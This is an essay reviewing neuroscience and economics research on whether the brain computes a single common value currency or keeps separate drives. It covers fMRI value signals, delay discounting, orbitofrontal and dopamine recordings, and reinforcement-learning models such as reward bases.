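Brain scans have tested for a common value scale across a wider range of goods than juices. According to the review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Chib and colleagues (2009) found a region in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the front of the brain) whose activity followed what people were willing to pay for money, trinkets and snacks. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that, across four categories of goods, activity followed people's preferences in that region, in the ventral striatum (a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards) and in part of the parietal cortex. The relationship held when the researchers left out any one category, so it did not depend on a single type of good.

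A meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues (2013) pooled many such scanning experiments. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* took its regions of interest from that analysis. It reports that, in the pooled results, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum reliably rose with value, both for money and for primary rewards such as food. It also reports that the pooled results for the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula included both positive and negative relationships with value.

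Activity that rises for both very good and very bad outcomes probably reflects how much an outcome matters. For outcomes worth −5, 0 and 5, a value signal would rise steadily, while an importance signal would be high, low and high again. If an experiment offered only outcomes worth 0 and 5, both signals would rise and researchers could not tell them apart. Many scanning experiments offer people only things they would be glad to have.

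In *Economic value in the Brain*, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) raise the related worry that when studies are pooled, the mix of tasks and goods may itself affect which regions appear to carry value. They limited their own meta-analysis to one kind of auction, in which a participant bids for an item and a random draw then sets the price. A participant who bids at least that price buys the item at that price. The best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Someone who values a snack at $3 but bids $4 may pay $3.50 for it, and if they bid $2, they may miss the chance to buy it for $2.50.

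An auction is a good way to measure value, but participants have to put every item on a single scale, in dollars. A brain signal that follows their bids shows that people can work out a single value when they need one, but they may not do so when they choose between a walk and a nap.

A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen across patches of tissue that each contain many neurons, so food and trinkets could activate the same patch through different cells. Even if the cells are the same, we should expect a shared signal from any agent that adds different values together, including one with separate drives for food and novelty.

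### Money today and money later

The most direct arguments that a single signal shows there are no separate systems come from the dispute over immediate and delayed rewards. Many people reverse their preferences as a reward draws near, like the agent that had to choose between five pellets and ten. One formula for this pattern gives a reward u its full value if it comes now and a value of β·δ^t·u if it comes after a delay t. The factor δ reduces value steadily with time, and β further reduces the value of any delayed reward. With β at 0.7 and δ at 0.98 per week, $25 in two weeks is worth $16.81, less than $20 today. If both rewards are moved four weeks later, the $25 is worth $15.50 and the $20 only $12.91.

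McClure and colleagues (2004) proposed that β and δ correspond to two brain systems. On this view, the limbic system, which includes regions rich in the neurotransmitter dopamine, responds mostly to immediate rewards, while the lateral prefrontal cortex and associated areas weigh rewards at any delay. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from none to six weeks, with at least two weeks between payments. Each participant received the payment from one of their choices.

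Four limbic areas (the ventral striatum, medial orbitofrontal cortex, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex) were more active when one of the options was money today. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were about equally active at every delay, and more active when the choice was difficult. When participants could have had money today but chose to wait, the lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were more active than the limbic ones. McClure and colleagues concluded that the two systems compete.

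One difficulty is that people value money today more than the same money later, so a general value signal would also be higher when immediate money is available. McClure and colleagues tried to subtract the effect of value by assuming a constant discount rate, for which the best fit was 7.5% per week. At that rate, $20 in two weeks is worth about $17. But someone might discount hyperbolically, so that a sum A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD), with k equal to 0.05. For them, the $20 is worth less than $12. The delay lowers its value by about $8, and the correction removes only about $3. A value signal's response to the remaining $5 would look like a special response to immediacy.

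Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, had participants choose between $20 now and a larger sum later. Because the immediate $20 never changed, any change in a value signal from one choice to the next had to come from the delayed sum. Kable and Glimcher used each participant's choices to estimate their discount rate, k, calculated what every delayed sum was worth to that participant, and looked for brain activity that rose and fell with that value. They found it in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, all of which McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system.

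The two accounts make different predictions about these regions. Suppose a person values $40 in a month the same as $20 now. If that is a compromise between an impatient system that values the $40 at $5 and a patient one that values it at $35, activity in the impatient system should correspond to $5. In Kable and Glimcher's scans, activity matched the person's own valuation, which would be $20 in this example. They therefore argued against separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards.

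The result rules out the claim that these three regions are an impatient evaluator that responds only or mainly to immediate money. It doesn't show how the regions arrive at the person's valuation. A region that received scores of $5 and $35 and averaged them to $20 would look exactly like the one in the scans.

This is more than a coincidence of the numbers. Imagine a large committee of evaluators, each of which discounts at its own constant rate r, so that it multiplies a reward's value by e^(−rD) after D days. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, low rates being the most common, the committee's average is

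∫₀^∞ e^(−rD) · (1/k)·e^(−r/k) dr = 1/(1 + kD)

which is the hyperbolic curve exactly. With k at 0.05 and a delay of 20 days, the average is 0.5. A single evaluator that discounts at the mean rate would give only 0.37, and the difference comes from the committee's patient members. A signal that tracks hyperbolic value perfectly is therefore just what many evaluators with different degrees of patience would produce between them. A single mechanism that computed the hyperbola directly would produce it too.

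Later work has found a brain region that may feed into the value signal. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic stimulation to interfere with this region, which lies towards the back of the brain and helps people focus on their own future. It reports that interactions between the region and the striatum modulate value signals during choices about delay. The region could be one of several evaluators, but it could equally work like the fluid gauge in a survival-seeking animal, supplying information about the future to a single evaluator.

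People may not value whole options in the first place. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* tested one model in which people weigh one whole option against another, and a second in which they compare amounts with amounts and delays with delays. The models' estimates of how strongly a person preferred one option had an average correlation of 0.66 for choices about delay and 0.47 for choices that affected another person, so a brain region that follows one estimate will tend to follow the other. The reward system's activity reflected which strategy the individual used. A match between brain activity and discounted value is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the brain stores a total value for each option.

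### Whether the signal is value at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, dispute an earlier step in the reasoning. They accept that much neural activity correlates with value but doubt that it represents value. They define value as a single number for an item's worth that can be compared across all kinds of items and is defined for the item itself, not only relative to the alternatives.

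Their most general complaint is that a valuable option also attracts attention, causes arousal and prompts more vigorous movement, and any of these confounds could drive a neuron's activity. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will necessarily correlate with the inferred value. Attention is especially hard to control for because people and animals can shift it without moving their eyes.

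Neurons that only identify the options could also be mistaken for value cells. Suppose each neuron responds to three juices at three arbitrary rates. The rates can fall in six possible orders, and two of these follow value, one rising from the worst juice to the best and the other falling. A third of the neurons would then appear to track value by chance. With four options the share drops to one in twelve, and varying the amounts of juice makes chance matches rarer still. This objection is therefore weaker against the original monkey experiments than against tasks with only a few fixed rewards.

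*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses some of the confounds. Kimmel and colleagues recorded brain activity in monkeys making decisions with costs and benefits. They could separate patterns of activity for the value of an offer, the choice the monkey made and the outcome it expected. The value pattern therefore didn't just reflect the monkey's plan to act, although attention could still have contributed to it.

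Hayden and Niv also argue that different ways of measuring value give different results, which should not happen if people consulted one stored number. Experimenters can also make someone prefer an item by repeatedly drawing attention to it. This should not change the item's value, but orbitofrontal activity changes along with the preference, so the activity may represent preference rather than value. Experimenters can measure value only through preference, so they cannot check whether a neuron tracks value when the two differ. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

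They think this problem is insurmountable for anyone who claims to have found value neurons. It does seem serious for value in their demanding sense. But it need not stop someone who only wants to know what drives choices, because a number that drives choices is a proximal currency whether or not it counts as "value".

Hayden and Niv also point out that neural responses often depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to reward B when it was paired with a better reward, A, and strongly when it was paired with a worse one, C. Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that the neurons represented relative preference, which would make their activity a result of the comparison, not an input to it. Padoa-Schioppa's formula allows another explanation. Suppose A, B and C are worth 4, 2 and 1, and each pairing sets its own range, starting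 from zero. Then B produces half of the cell's maximum rise in firing when paired with A, and all of it when paired with C. The cell would still be following B's value, but on a scale set by the better reward in each pair.

To settle such questions, Hayden and Niv propose testing whether the signal adds up. If a monkey sees a new combination of two pictures, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, its neurons should respond as they do to a different picture that promises 0.2 ml. Attention or a shared movement plan could not easily explain that match. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

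Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, came fairly close to running the test Hayden and Niv asked for. Their monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards, and as the animals consumed more, one reward lost its appeal faster than the other. The activity of orbitofrontal neurons changed in line with the values implied by the monkeys' choices. This supports value coding better than most single-reward experiments do. Even a result that fully passed Hayden and Niv's test would not show how many goals an animal has, because separate scores for hunger and thirst can be added into a single value just as hours of expected survival can.

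A signal could also represent value without affecting the choice. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, review experiments in which rats chose between different amounts of different food pellets, much as the monkeys chose between juices. When the experimenters switched off the orbitofrontal cortex with light, well-trained rats chose as before. Switching it off did change their choices when one kind of pellet had changed in value because the rat had just eaten its fill of it. Zhou and colleagues also describe orbitofrontal neurons that distinguish between positions in a sequence of smells even when the smell and the expected reward are identical. They suggest that the region maps the structure of a task, and that value is one thing an animal can work out from the map.

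In mice, by contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* that switching off a similar region made choices between juices erratic and the relative value of the juices unstable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that experience explains some exceptions of this kind, since an animal that has made a choice thousands of times may no longer need to calculate anything. If so, a signal that guides choices early in training may still be recorded later without influencing them.

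### Choosing well without storing values

Hayden and Niv also need to explain how an animal could choose sensibly without computing values. One of their examples is a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Possible sites differ in about twenty features that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these features, badly, and returns to advertise the site if it seems good enough. The sites then compete for supporters, and a site that gains support attracts still more. Counting each site's supporters would give a single number that loosely tracked its quality, even though no bee had worked out the site's overall value.

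Their main proposal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science about learning from rewards. Some of its methods learn a *policy*, a set of tendencies to act, without learning the value of each action. In one such method, a part called the critic predicts the average reward in the current situation. A part called the actor then becomes more likely to repeat an action that brought more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely to repeat one that brought less.

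Suppose an animal has four levers that deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If it starts by pressing them equally often, the average is 2.25 drops. The third lever gives 0.75 more than the critic predicted, so the animal presses it more often. The first gives 1.25 less, so the animal presses it less often and eventually stops. As the average approaches 3, the reward from the two best levers comes to match the critic's prediction. By then the animal may have settled entirely on the third lever, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth lever is worth just as much, but nothing in the actor records this. The critic doesn't contain the value of individual levers either, because it predicts only the average.

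Hayden and Niv think people often learn this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing one. This is hard to explain if they had stored values, but easy to explain if they had stored a habit of picking one option and avoiding the other. However, people might also make this mistake if their brains stored values on a scale that stretched to fit each context and failed to correct for the stretching.

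### Sripada's defence of a common currency

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies to these arguments by distinguishing when an agent learns from when it decides. A policy learner may not consult values when it acts, but it could not have learned the policy without them. Each adjustment to its tendencies depends on the total reward that followed, and calculating that total requires measuring nourishment and safety on one scale. Sripada concludes that all reinforcement learning uses a common currency, though some methods use it only during learning.

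That seems right about how such learners acquire their policies, but it is less effective as a defence of the claim that they use a currency when choosing. By Spurrett's definition, a proximal currency must operate in the process that produces the choice, and the animal with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 could lose every trace of its past rewards and still press the third lever. If the currency operates during learning instead, the recordings also become harder to interpret, because most of them come from animals in the middle of deciding.

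Sripada's other main distinction is between a currency at the *options level*, which ranks the things to choose, and one at the *meta level*, which ranks the brain systems competing to guide the choice. Suppose one system plans ahead and gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while another has learned a policy and simply recommends B. A score of 12 can't be compared with a bare recommendation, but the brain could still choose which system to follow based on each one's past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes.

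An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose planning finds the better option 90% of the time but takes effort equivalent to 3 units of reward, habit finds it 70% of the time with no effort, and the worse option gives no reward. With 10 units at stake, planning is worth 9 − 3 = 6 and habit is worth 7, so habit wins. With 40 at stake, planning wins by 33 to 28. If planning were no more accurate than habit, raising the stakes would never make it worthwhile. Sripada cites experiments by Kool and colleagues that fit this pattern. People planned more when the rewards for accuracy were larger, but not in settings where planning did not improve accuracy, an exception that a rule of "plan when the stakes are high" would not explain.

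Sripada concedes that someone who uses a heuristic, a shortcut such as the castaway's rule for campsites, does not choose on the basis of each option's total value. He argues that value still enters when people learn which shortcut to use, and he cites experiments that favour this account, but he acknowledges that the evidence is not decisive. He answers the objection that preferences shift with context by arguing that a value scale inside the choosing process need not produce consistent choices.

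This defence does not require a single goal. Sripada writes that valuation "can be multidimensional and hierarchical", meaning that an agent may first score the separate attributes of an option and then combine the scores. In his description of reinforcement learning, the agent has several "intrinsic aims", such as nourishment and safety, each weighted by its importance. This is the same weighted sum, V = Σ w_i(s)·u_i(x), and its terms represent aims that the agent pursues for their own sake. Nourishment is one of the things that the total consists of, so the agent does not seek it as a way of increasing the total. This is a reason not to treat the total as the agent's real goal.

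The meta-level currency fits even less well with the idea of a unified agent, because a brain with only one system for choosing would not need it. Still, the planner and the habit system in the example differ only in how they pursue the same reward, unlike hunger and thirst, which are drives toward different things.

Researchers still disagree about whether any such currency resolves conflicts between decision-making systems. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis*, a recent preprint, argues that a single currency is unlikely to do so. It suggests that some systems may use a currency internally, while others probably work in ways that a common currency cannot describe. It also suggests that where two systems each have their own currency, differences between the currencies may have measurable effects on neurons and behaviour.

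*Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* describes behavioural experiments in which people chose between options whose value they had learned from experience and options whose value appeared in explicit symbols. If the brain converted both into the same currency, the way people learned a value should not affect their choices. But people gave too little weight to the values they had learned from experience. A defender of the common currency hypothesis could reply that they trusted a stated number more than their own memory and lowered their estimate of the remembered value accordingly. Repeating the experiment with people who had learned the experienced values thoroughly, and could report them accurately, would help test that reply.

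## Brain recordings of the parts behind the signal

If a value signal is a total, the scores that go into it should exist somewhere in the brain. Researchers have found good candidates for these scores in people judging T-shirts and snacks and in the dopamine neurons of thirsty mice. It is less clear whether the candidates represent separate drives, because even an animal that wanted only to survive would have to keep track of food and water separately.

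### T-shirts and snacks

Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2013), in *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC Reflect the Integration of Attribute Value*, used T-shirts printed with Korean words so that they could vary two parts of a shirt's value separately, the look of the word and its meaning. None of the 36 participants knew Korean, so on the first day they could rate the look of 90 words, in various colours and fonts, without being swayed by the meaning. They rated the English translations separately. Words like "joy" scored well for meaning and words like "betrayal" scored badly, but pleasant, neutral and unpleasant words scored about the same for look on average.

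Over the next two days the participants learned what a third of the words meant. They saw another third just as often without learning their meanings. Then, in a scanner, they rated how much they would like to own shirts printed with words from both sets, knowing that one of the shirts would arrive in the post.

Activity in the fusiform gyrus, which processes visual features, followed the value of how a word looked but not of what it meant. The posterior superior temporal gyrus, which processes meaning, showed the reverse pattern. Activity in both regions was linked to activity in the part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that followed the value of the whole shirt. Lim and colleagues take this as support for the idea that specialised regions compute the value of each attribute and pass it to the frontal region, which combines them.

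A link between two regions in a scan doesn't show which way information flows between them, but the timing of activity helps somewhat. In *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Harris, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people evaluated foods. Value-related activity appeared towards the back of the head 150 to 250 milliseconds after the food came into view, and had moved to the front by 700 to 800 milliseconds. The frontal cortex may also contain some of the parts behind the signal. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (2024) reports one frontal area that tracked the value of both sounds and images, and separate orbitofrontal areas that tracked the value of each.

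This is good evidence that the total has parts. But the buyer of a T-shirt may want handsome lettering and a pleasant meaning only because both help make a good impression, so it would be odd to say the buyer has a rival drive for each.

Taste and health look more like competing goals. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) asked 37 dieters to rate 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. Each dieter then chose between a food they had rated neutral on both and each of the other foods, knowing that one of these choices would be carried out. From these choices, the researchers classed 19 dieters as self-controllers, who mostly turned down tasty but unhealthy food, and 18 as non-self-controllers, who chose by taste alone.

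In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much participants wanted the food on offer. It rose with both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only with taste in the others. The weighted sum from the mathematics of drives describes this difference. If a cake scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, a dieter who puts a weight of 1 on taste and none on health values it at 2 and eats it. If the weight on health rises to 1.5, the cake's value falls to −1.

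However, the method guaranteed part of this result. Hare and colleagues grouped people by their choices and measured the signal at the spots in the brain where it best tracked each person's choices. If someone's choices depend on health, a signal that tracks those choices must depend on health too.

McClure and colleagues had assigned the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region further up and to the side, to the patient system in their account of two competing systems. It was more active when dieters resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. If it were scoring foods by health, its activity should also have followed the health ratings, but it did not. Hare and colleagues conclude that it changes how much health counts in the frontal total, acting indirectly through a neighbouring region. This is evidence against a rival evaluator in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The scans do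 not show whether the health score came from an evaluator elsewhere with its own target or from a dieter's general knowledge about what helps people live longer.

### A network with value as its output

Most models of choice take values as given and explain how the brain picks the larger one. In *Bridging across functional models*, Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021) propose that the orbitofrontal cortex makes those values. They model it as a two-layer artificial neural network. Cells in the input layer respond to features of an item, such as a food's nutrients (which Suzuki and colleagues studied in 2017) or its taste and healthiness. Cells in the integration layer combine these features, and a cell further downstream can compute the item's value as a weighted sum of their activity.

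A patch of brain can appear to carry a single value signal in a scanner even when electrodes show that its cells respond to different things. If one cell fires at twice the amount of food in an option and another at twice the amount of water, an option with 4 units of food and 1 of water gives rates of 8 and 2. An option with 1 unit of food and 4 of water gives 2 and 8. The average rate is 5 both times, which is also the value of each option if the animal adds food and water. Someone who measured only the average would see a value signal, but someone who recorded the cells separately could tell which option was on offer.

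Many real cells fire less as value rises. In the simulations that matched the weak positive correlations typical of human recordings, an average of 52.2% of the cells fired more as value rose. In an earlier set of monkey recordings, the figure was 53.8%. Even such a narrow majority can make the total firing rise with value. If 52 cells each gain one spike per unit of value and 48 each lose one, the total rises by four spikes per unit.

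The model also offers another explanation for the orbitofrontal neurons that led Zhou and colleagues to suggest that the region maps a task. Pessiglione and Daunizeau reply that a position in a task may just be a set of features, which the input layer of a network that computes value would contain. The region should then carry signals for both task position and value.

They also simulated brain damage, using an extended network in which the same cells could hold the values of the current item and the previous one, each with its own set of weights. Removing cells from the integration layer damaged the two sets of weights differently, so an item's value depended on whether it came first or second. Preferences then began to form cycles, as they do in some patients with damage to this region. When more than 70% of the integration cells were gone, cycles became more common than random values would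 produce. Circular choices can therefore come from damage to a single evaluator, without rival drives.

The model does not specify goals. Pessiglione and Daunizeau deliberately leave open what the features are, so the same design could predict hours of survival or add up hunger and thirst.

### Separate dopamine signals for water and food

Bodily needs are better candidates for drives than lettering is, and much of the research on them concerns dopamine. On the standard account, dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The rest of the brain uses this error to correct its expectations. If there is only one such signal, food, water and all other rewards must be measured on the same scale during learning.

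Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded individual dopamine neurons in mice that had gone without water overnight and then drank for five minutes. As expected, some of the neurons (22%) became active in time with the licking. A second wave of activity started in 39% of the neurons about ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was already gone. Water takes roughly that long to get into the blood. Drinking salt water, which dehydrates, triggered the first response but not the second. When the researchers put water directly into the stomach, the second response occurred without any drinking.

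Liquid food in the stomach also activated dopamine neurons, 10% of them during the infusion and 13% afterwards. But how strongly a neuron responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to food at the same stage of digestion, so different neurons responded to different needs.

Thirst appears to act on this system like the weight w_i(s) in the sum. When Grove and colleagues stimulated thirst-promoting neurons in mice that had drunk enough, the stimulation alone barely changed dopamine activity, but it increased the dopamine response to water.

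To test whether mice learn from the delayed response, Grove and colleagues gave them two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one flavour triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other triggered an infusion of saline. The mice soon preferred the flavour paired with water. They did not learn this preference if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after the drink was gone, while water was entering the blood. So learning which drink rehydrates them depends on dopamine neurons being active during that period. But the silencing did not target a particular type of dopamine neuron, so it does not prove that the neurons that track water were responsible for the learning.

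Signals that predict food and water look less separate. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, trained mice to go to one port when a tone signaled food and to another when a different tone signaled water. Both tones triggered responses in 72% of 84 dopamine neurons in hungry mice and 62% of 69 in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other.

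The size of the response still depended on need. In recordings of many neurons at once, the water tone produced nearly twice the response of the food tone in thirsty mice (8.4 against 4.4 on a standardised scale). In hungry mice, the food tone produced the larger response (7.6 against 4.6). Because the same neurons responded to both tones, Mamaligas and colleagues think need probably adjusts the signals before they reach these neurons.

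Perhaps this division is to be expected, since a mouse choosing between two tones benefits from comparing them on one scale, while a mouse learning what a drink did for its body has to know which need the drink met. Either way, a single brain system can contain something close to a total at one moment and separate parts a few minutes later, so whether a researcher finds one signal or several may depend on when they look.

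### Reward bases

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a model of how separate learning about food and water could produce one flexible value. In the standard model, an animal learns a single number for each situation x, its expected future reward. In the reward bases model it learns a separate number V_i(x) for each kind of reward i, such as food, water or salt. Each number has its own prediction error,

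δ_i = r_i(x) + γV_i(x′) − V_i(x)

where r_i(x) is the amount of that kind of reward received now, x′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount for delay. If an animal expects 3 units of water and gets 5, with nothing more to come, the water error is 2 and the food error is unaffected. The animal then revises V_i by a fraction of its error. When it has to choose, it weights each prediction by its current need m_i and adds them up:

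V(x) = Σ m_i·V_i(x)

The model has the same form as the sum of weighted drives, but it also describes how the scores are learned and predicts what happens when needs change. As long as the needs stay the same, it gives exactly the same values as a single learned number, so nobody could tell the two apart by recording the total.

Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on rats. The rats learned that one lever signalled a sugar solution and another signalled an extremely salty solution, which they disliked. The experimenters then gave them drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never been in. The rats approached the salt lever at once, before they had tasted salt in that state.

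Suppose each lever delivers one unit of its own solution and the weights are normally 1 for sugar and −1 for salt, so the sugar lever is worth 1 and the salt lever −1. When the rat is deprived of salt and the weight on salt changes to 1, the salt lever is immediately worth 1 as well. A rat with a single learned number for each lever still has −1 stored for the salt lever and has to taste the salt to revise it. If each taste closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and the new reward of 1, the stored value rises to −0.8 after the first taste and −0.62 after the second, and becomes positive only after the seventh.

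The experiment therefore rules out a single stored value as the whole explanation, but it does not show that the rat has separate drives. A planner could do just as well by remembering that the lever brings salt and working out that salt would now help it survive. An animal could also use a *successor representation*, a table of how often each situation tends to lead to every other, which it can combine with any new set of rewards. Millidge and colleagues prefer their model partly because it stores fewer numbers. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stores 36 × 3 = 108 numbers, while the successor representation stores 36 × 36 = 1,296.

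The drawback is that the kinds of reward have to be fixed in advance. A rat that has never lacked salt can use this method only if its brain was already keeping a record of salt, and Millidge and colleagues assume that evolution built in that ability. The basic model also predicts that animals learn about food equally well whether they are full or hungry, which doesn't seem to be true of real animals. In a revised version, need scales the prediction errors as well as the final sum.

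If the model is right, some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about one kind of reward than another. The only suitable published recordings that Millidge and colleagues knew of came from 19 neurons in one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. Its two favourite rewards were the largest amount of each. If there were a single teaching signal, the pictures for these two rewards should both have excited every neuron, and the neurons most excited by one should have been the most excited by the other. But the responses to the two pictures were not positively correlated, and one neuron's firing fell below its resting rate at the picture for the large piece of banana. In seven of the 19 neurons, the response to value depended significantly on the type of reward, compared with about one expected by chance.

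All 19 neurons also responded to overall value, and most seemed to encode a mixture of the two errors. This is compatible with the model, since a simulated network with such mixed neurons still learned the right values. But Mamaligas and colleagues found a positive correlation between responses to food and water cues in mice, whereas the monkey showed none. Nineteen neurons from one animal are too few to decide which pattern is typical. Banana and juice also separate hunger from thirst poorly, since both contain water and sugar. The model fits fruit flies better, because different dopamine neurons in the fly respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli, and mostly connect to their own compartments.

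### How many teaching signals

Even in the 1997 study that established the standard account, only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons fitted it. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) report that several groups now propose that different dopamine neurons serve several value predictions learned in parallel. The reward bases model is one such proposal. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably between paradigms, and that it will either improve the standard account considerably or give it up.

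Some recent results make it risky to count goals by counting teaching signals. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, and later that a cue predicted reward. Release tracked errors in both kinds of prediction, so a dopamine signal for an unexpected tone is not evidence of a drive for tones. Similarly, a neuron that responds differently to banana and juice might be encoding the reward's identity or amount rather than its value to a hungry or thirsty animal.

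A single kind of reward can also produce different teaching signals. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) reports that dopamine in one part of the striatum fits an error based only on the reward a stimulus predicts, leaving out the animal's other reasons to expect a reward. Suppose an animal expects 0.7 units of reward, 0.4 because of the stimulus and 0.3 because rewards are common in this task, and it receives 1 unit. The full error is 0.3, but the error based on the stimulus alone is 0.6. A researcher who recorded both would find two teaching signals, even if the animal were working only for water. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) reports that the balance between stimulus intensity and reward prediction error varies by region, with some dopamine signals giving more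 weight to intensity.

A single teaching signal would not be evidence of one goal either, because an animal could add up the rewards from several drives before computing the error.

### Setpoints and the source of reward

All these models include a reward without explaining what makes it one. Juechems and Summerfield argue in *Where does value come from?* that this needs explaining. A video game gives out points, but an animal in nature receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value itself. They call this the "reward paradox".

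Their answer builds on old theories of *homeostasis*, the regulation of bodily states such as temperature and hydration. An animal has a setpoint for each state, and a reward is whatever brings it closer to its setpoints. They suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like money, health and moral worth.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If we measure its straight-line distance from the setpoint, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A unit of food reduces this to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, and a unit of water reduces it to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, so the animal should drink. If it were short of food alone, a unit of food would reduce the distance from 3 to 2, for a reward of 1. Thirst therefore makes food less rewarding in this model. In the reward bases model, by contrast, a unit of food is worth the same to a hungry animal whether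 or not it is thirsty, unless thirst alters the weight on food. Recordings of the food signal during thirst could help to choose between these combination rules.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) develops the mathematics for bodily needs and describes how hunger signals could reach dopamine neurons, for example through cells in the hypothalamus that respond to the body's energy stores. However, its agent learns only one overall value. Millidge and colleagues point out that the agent would therefore have to taste salt in its new bodily state before revising the value of the salt lever.

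An animal that minimises a single distance may still have several goals. Juechems and Summerfield write that the ultimate aim is balance among all the setpoints, which people might call wellbeing. But this balance is like the total in Sripada's account. Having enough water is part of it rather than a means to it, so the setpoints can still belong to separate drives.

### When an ingredient is a drive

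A component isn't necessarily a drive just because it would lead to different choices on its own. A shopper who judged T-shirts only by their lettering would buy different ones from a shopper who judged only by what the words meant, and a chess program that used only one part of its score would choose different moves from one that used another. Nor is a component necessarily a drive because it responds to need, since the value of water rises with thirst even in an animal that wants only to survive.

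Finding out what sets the weight on a component would be more informative. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus could set the weight on salt by comparing the body's salt level with a fixed optimum. If nothing else affects the weight, it won't change with what the rat learns about the effects of salt, and salt is the target of a drive. If the weight is instead an estimate of how much salt will help the rat survive, it should fall once the rat has good evidence that salt no longer helps, even while the rat's salt level remains low.

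People are easier to inform than rats, so researchers could repeat the experiment on dieters, give them convincing evidence that a certain improvement in blood pressure makes no difference to how long or how well people live, and scan them again. If the frontal signal stopped responding to blood pressure, the dieters had valued it as a means. If the signal kept responding after they had understood and accepted the evidence, that would be a reason to think they valued it for its own sake, or at least that a habit had continued after it stopped being useful. The evidence has to be about health itself. Convincing the dieters that some foods they had avoided are harmless would change their health ratings of those foods, but this would show only that they believed the evidence.

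How a component learns could help rule out the habit. In the reward bases model, the prediction for water changes only when an animal gets more or less water than it expected. In a learner with one goal, the weight on water should also change when water arrives as predicted but repeatedly fails to produce the result the learner wanted it for. Grove and colleagues have shown that a drink's taste can be separated from its effect on the body. To settle the matter, a recording would also have to separate that effect from whatever good it normally does the animal.

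## What choices alone reveal

Often an observer has only a record of an agent's choices and no recordings of its brain. Whether those choices are consistent does not show whether the agent has one goal or several.

Economists have an exact test of consistency called independence of irrelevant alternatives. An agent passes if, whenever it picks an option from a menu, it also picks that option from every smaller menu that still contains it. Someone who orders steak from a menu of steak, chicken and fish should still order steak when the fish has run out. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) note in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that an agent passes exactly when a single ranking of the options explains all its choices.

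### Consistent choices from several drives

An animal with several drives chooses consistently as long as the weights on those drives stay the same, because the value of each meal then doesn't depend on what else is on offer. This holds whether the animal adds its weighted scores or goes by the largest. Consistent choices suggest that an agent's weights don't shift when the options change, but they aren't evidence of a single goal unless we define "goal" very loosely.

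Someone who switches between two standards can also be consistent. Suppose a diner orders the tastiest dish on the menu if it scores above 6 for taste, and otherwise orders the healthiest. Curry scores 9 for taste, pie 7, soup 5 and salad 4, and salad is healthier than soup. The diner's choices from any menu of these dishes fit the ranking curry, pie, salad, soup. Kalai and colleagues show that choices made with a switch of this form always fit a single ranking.

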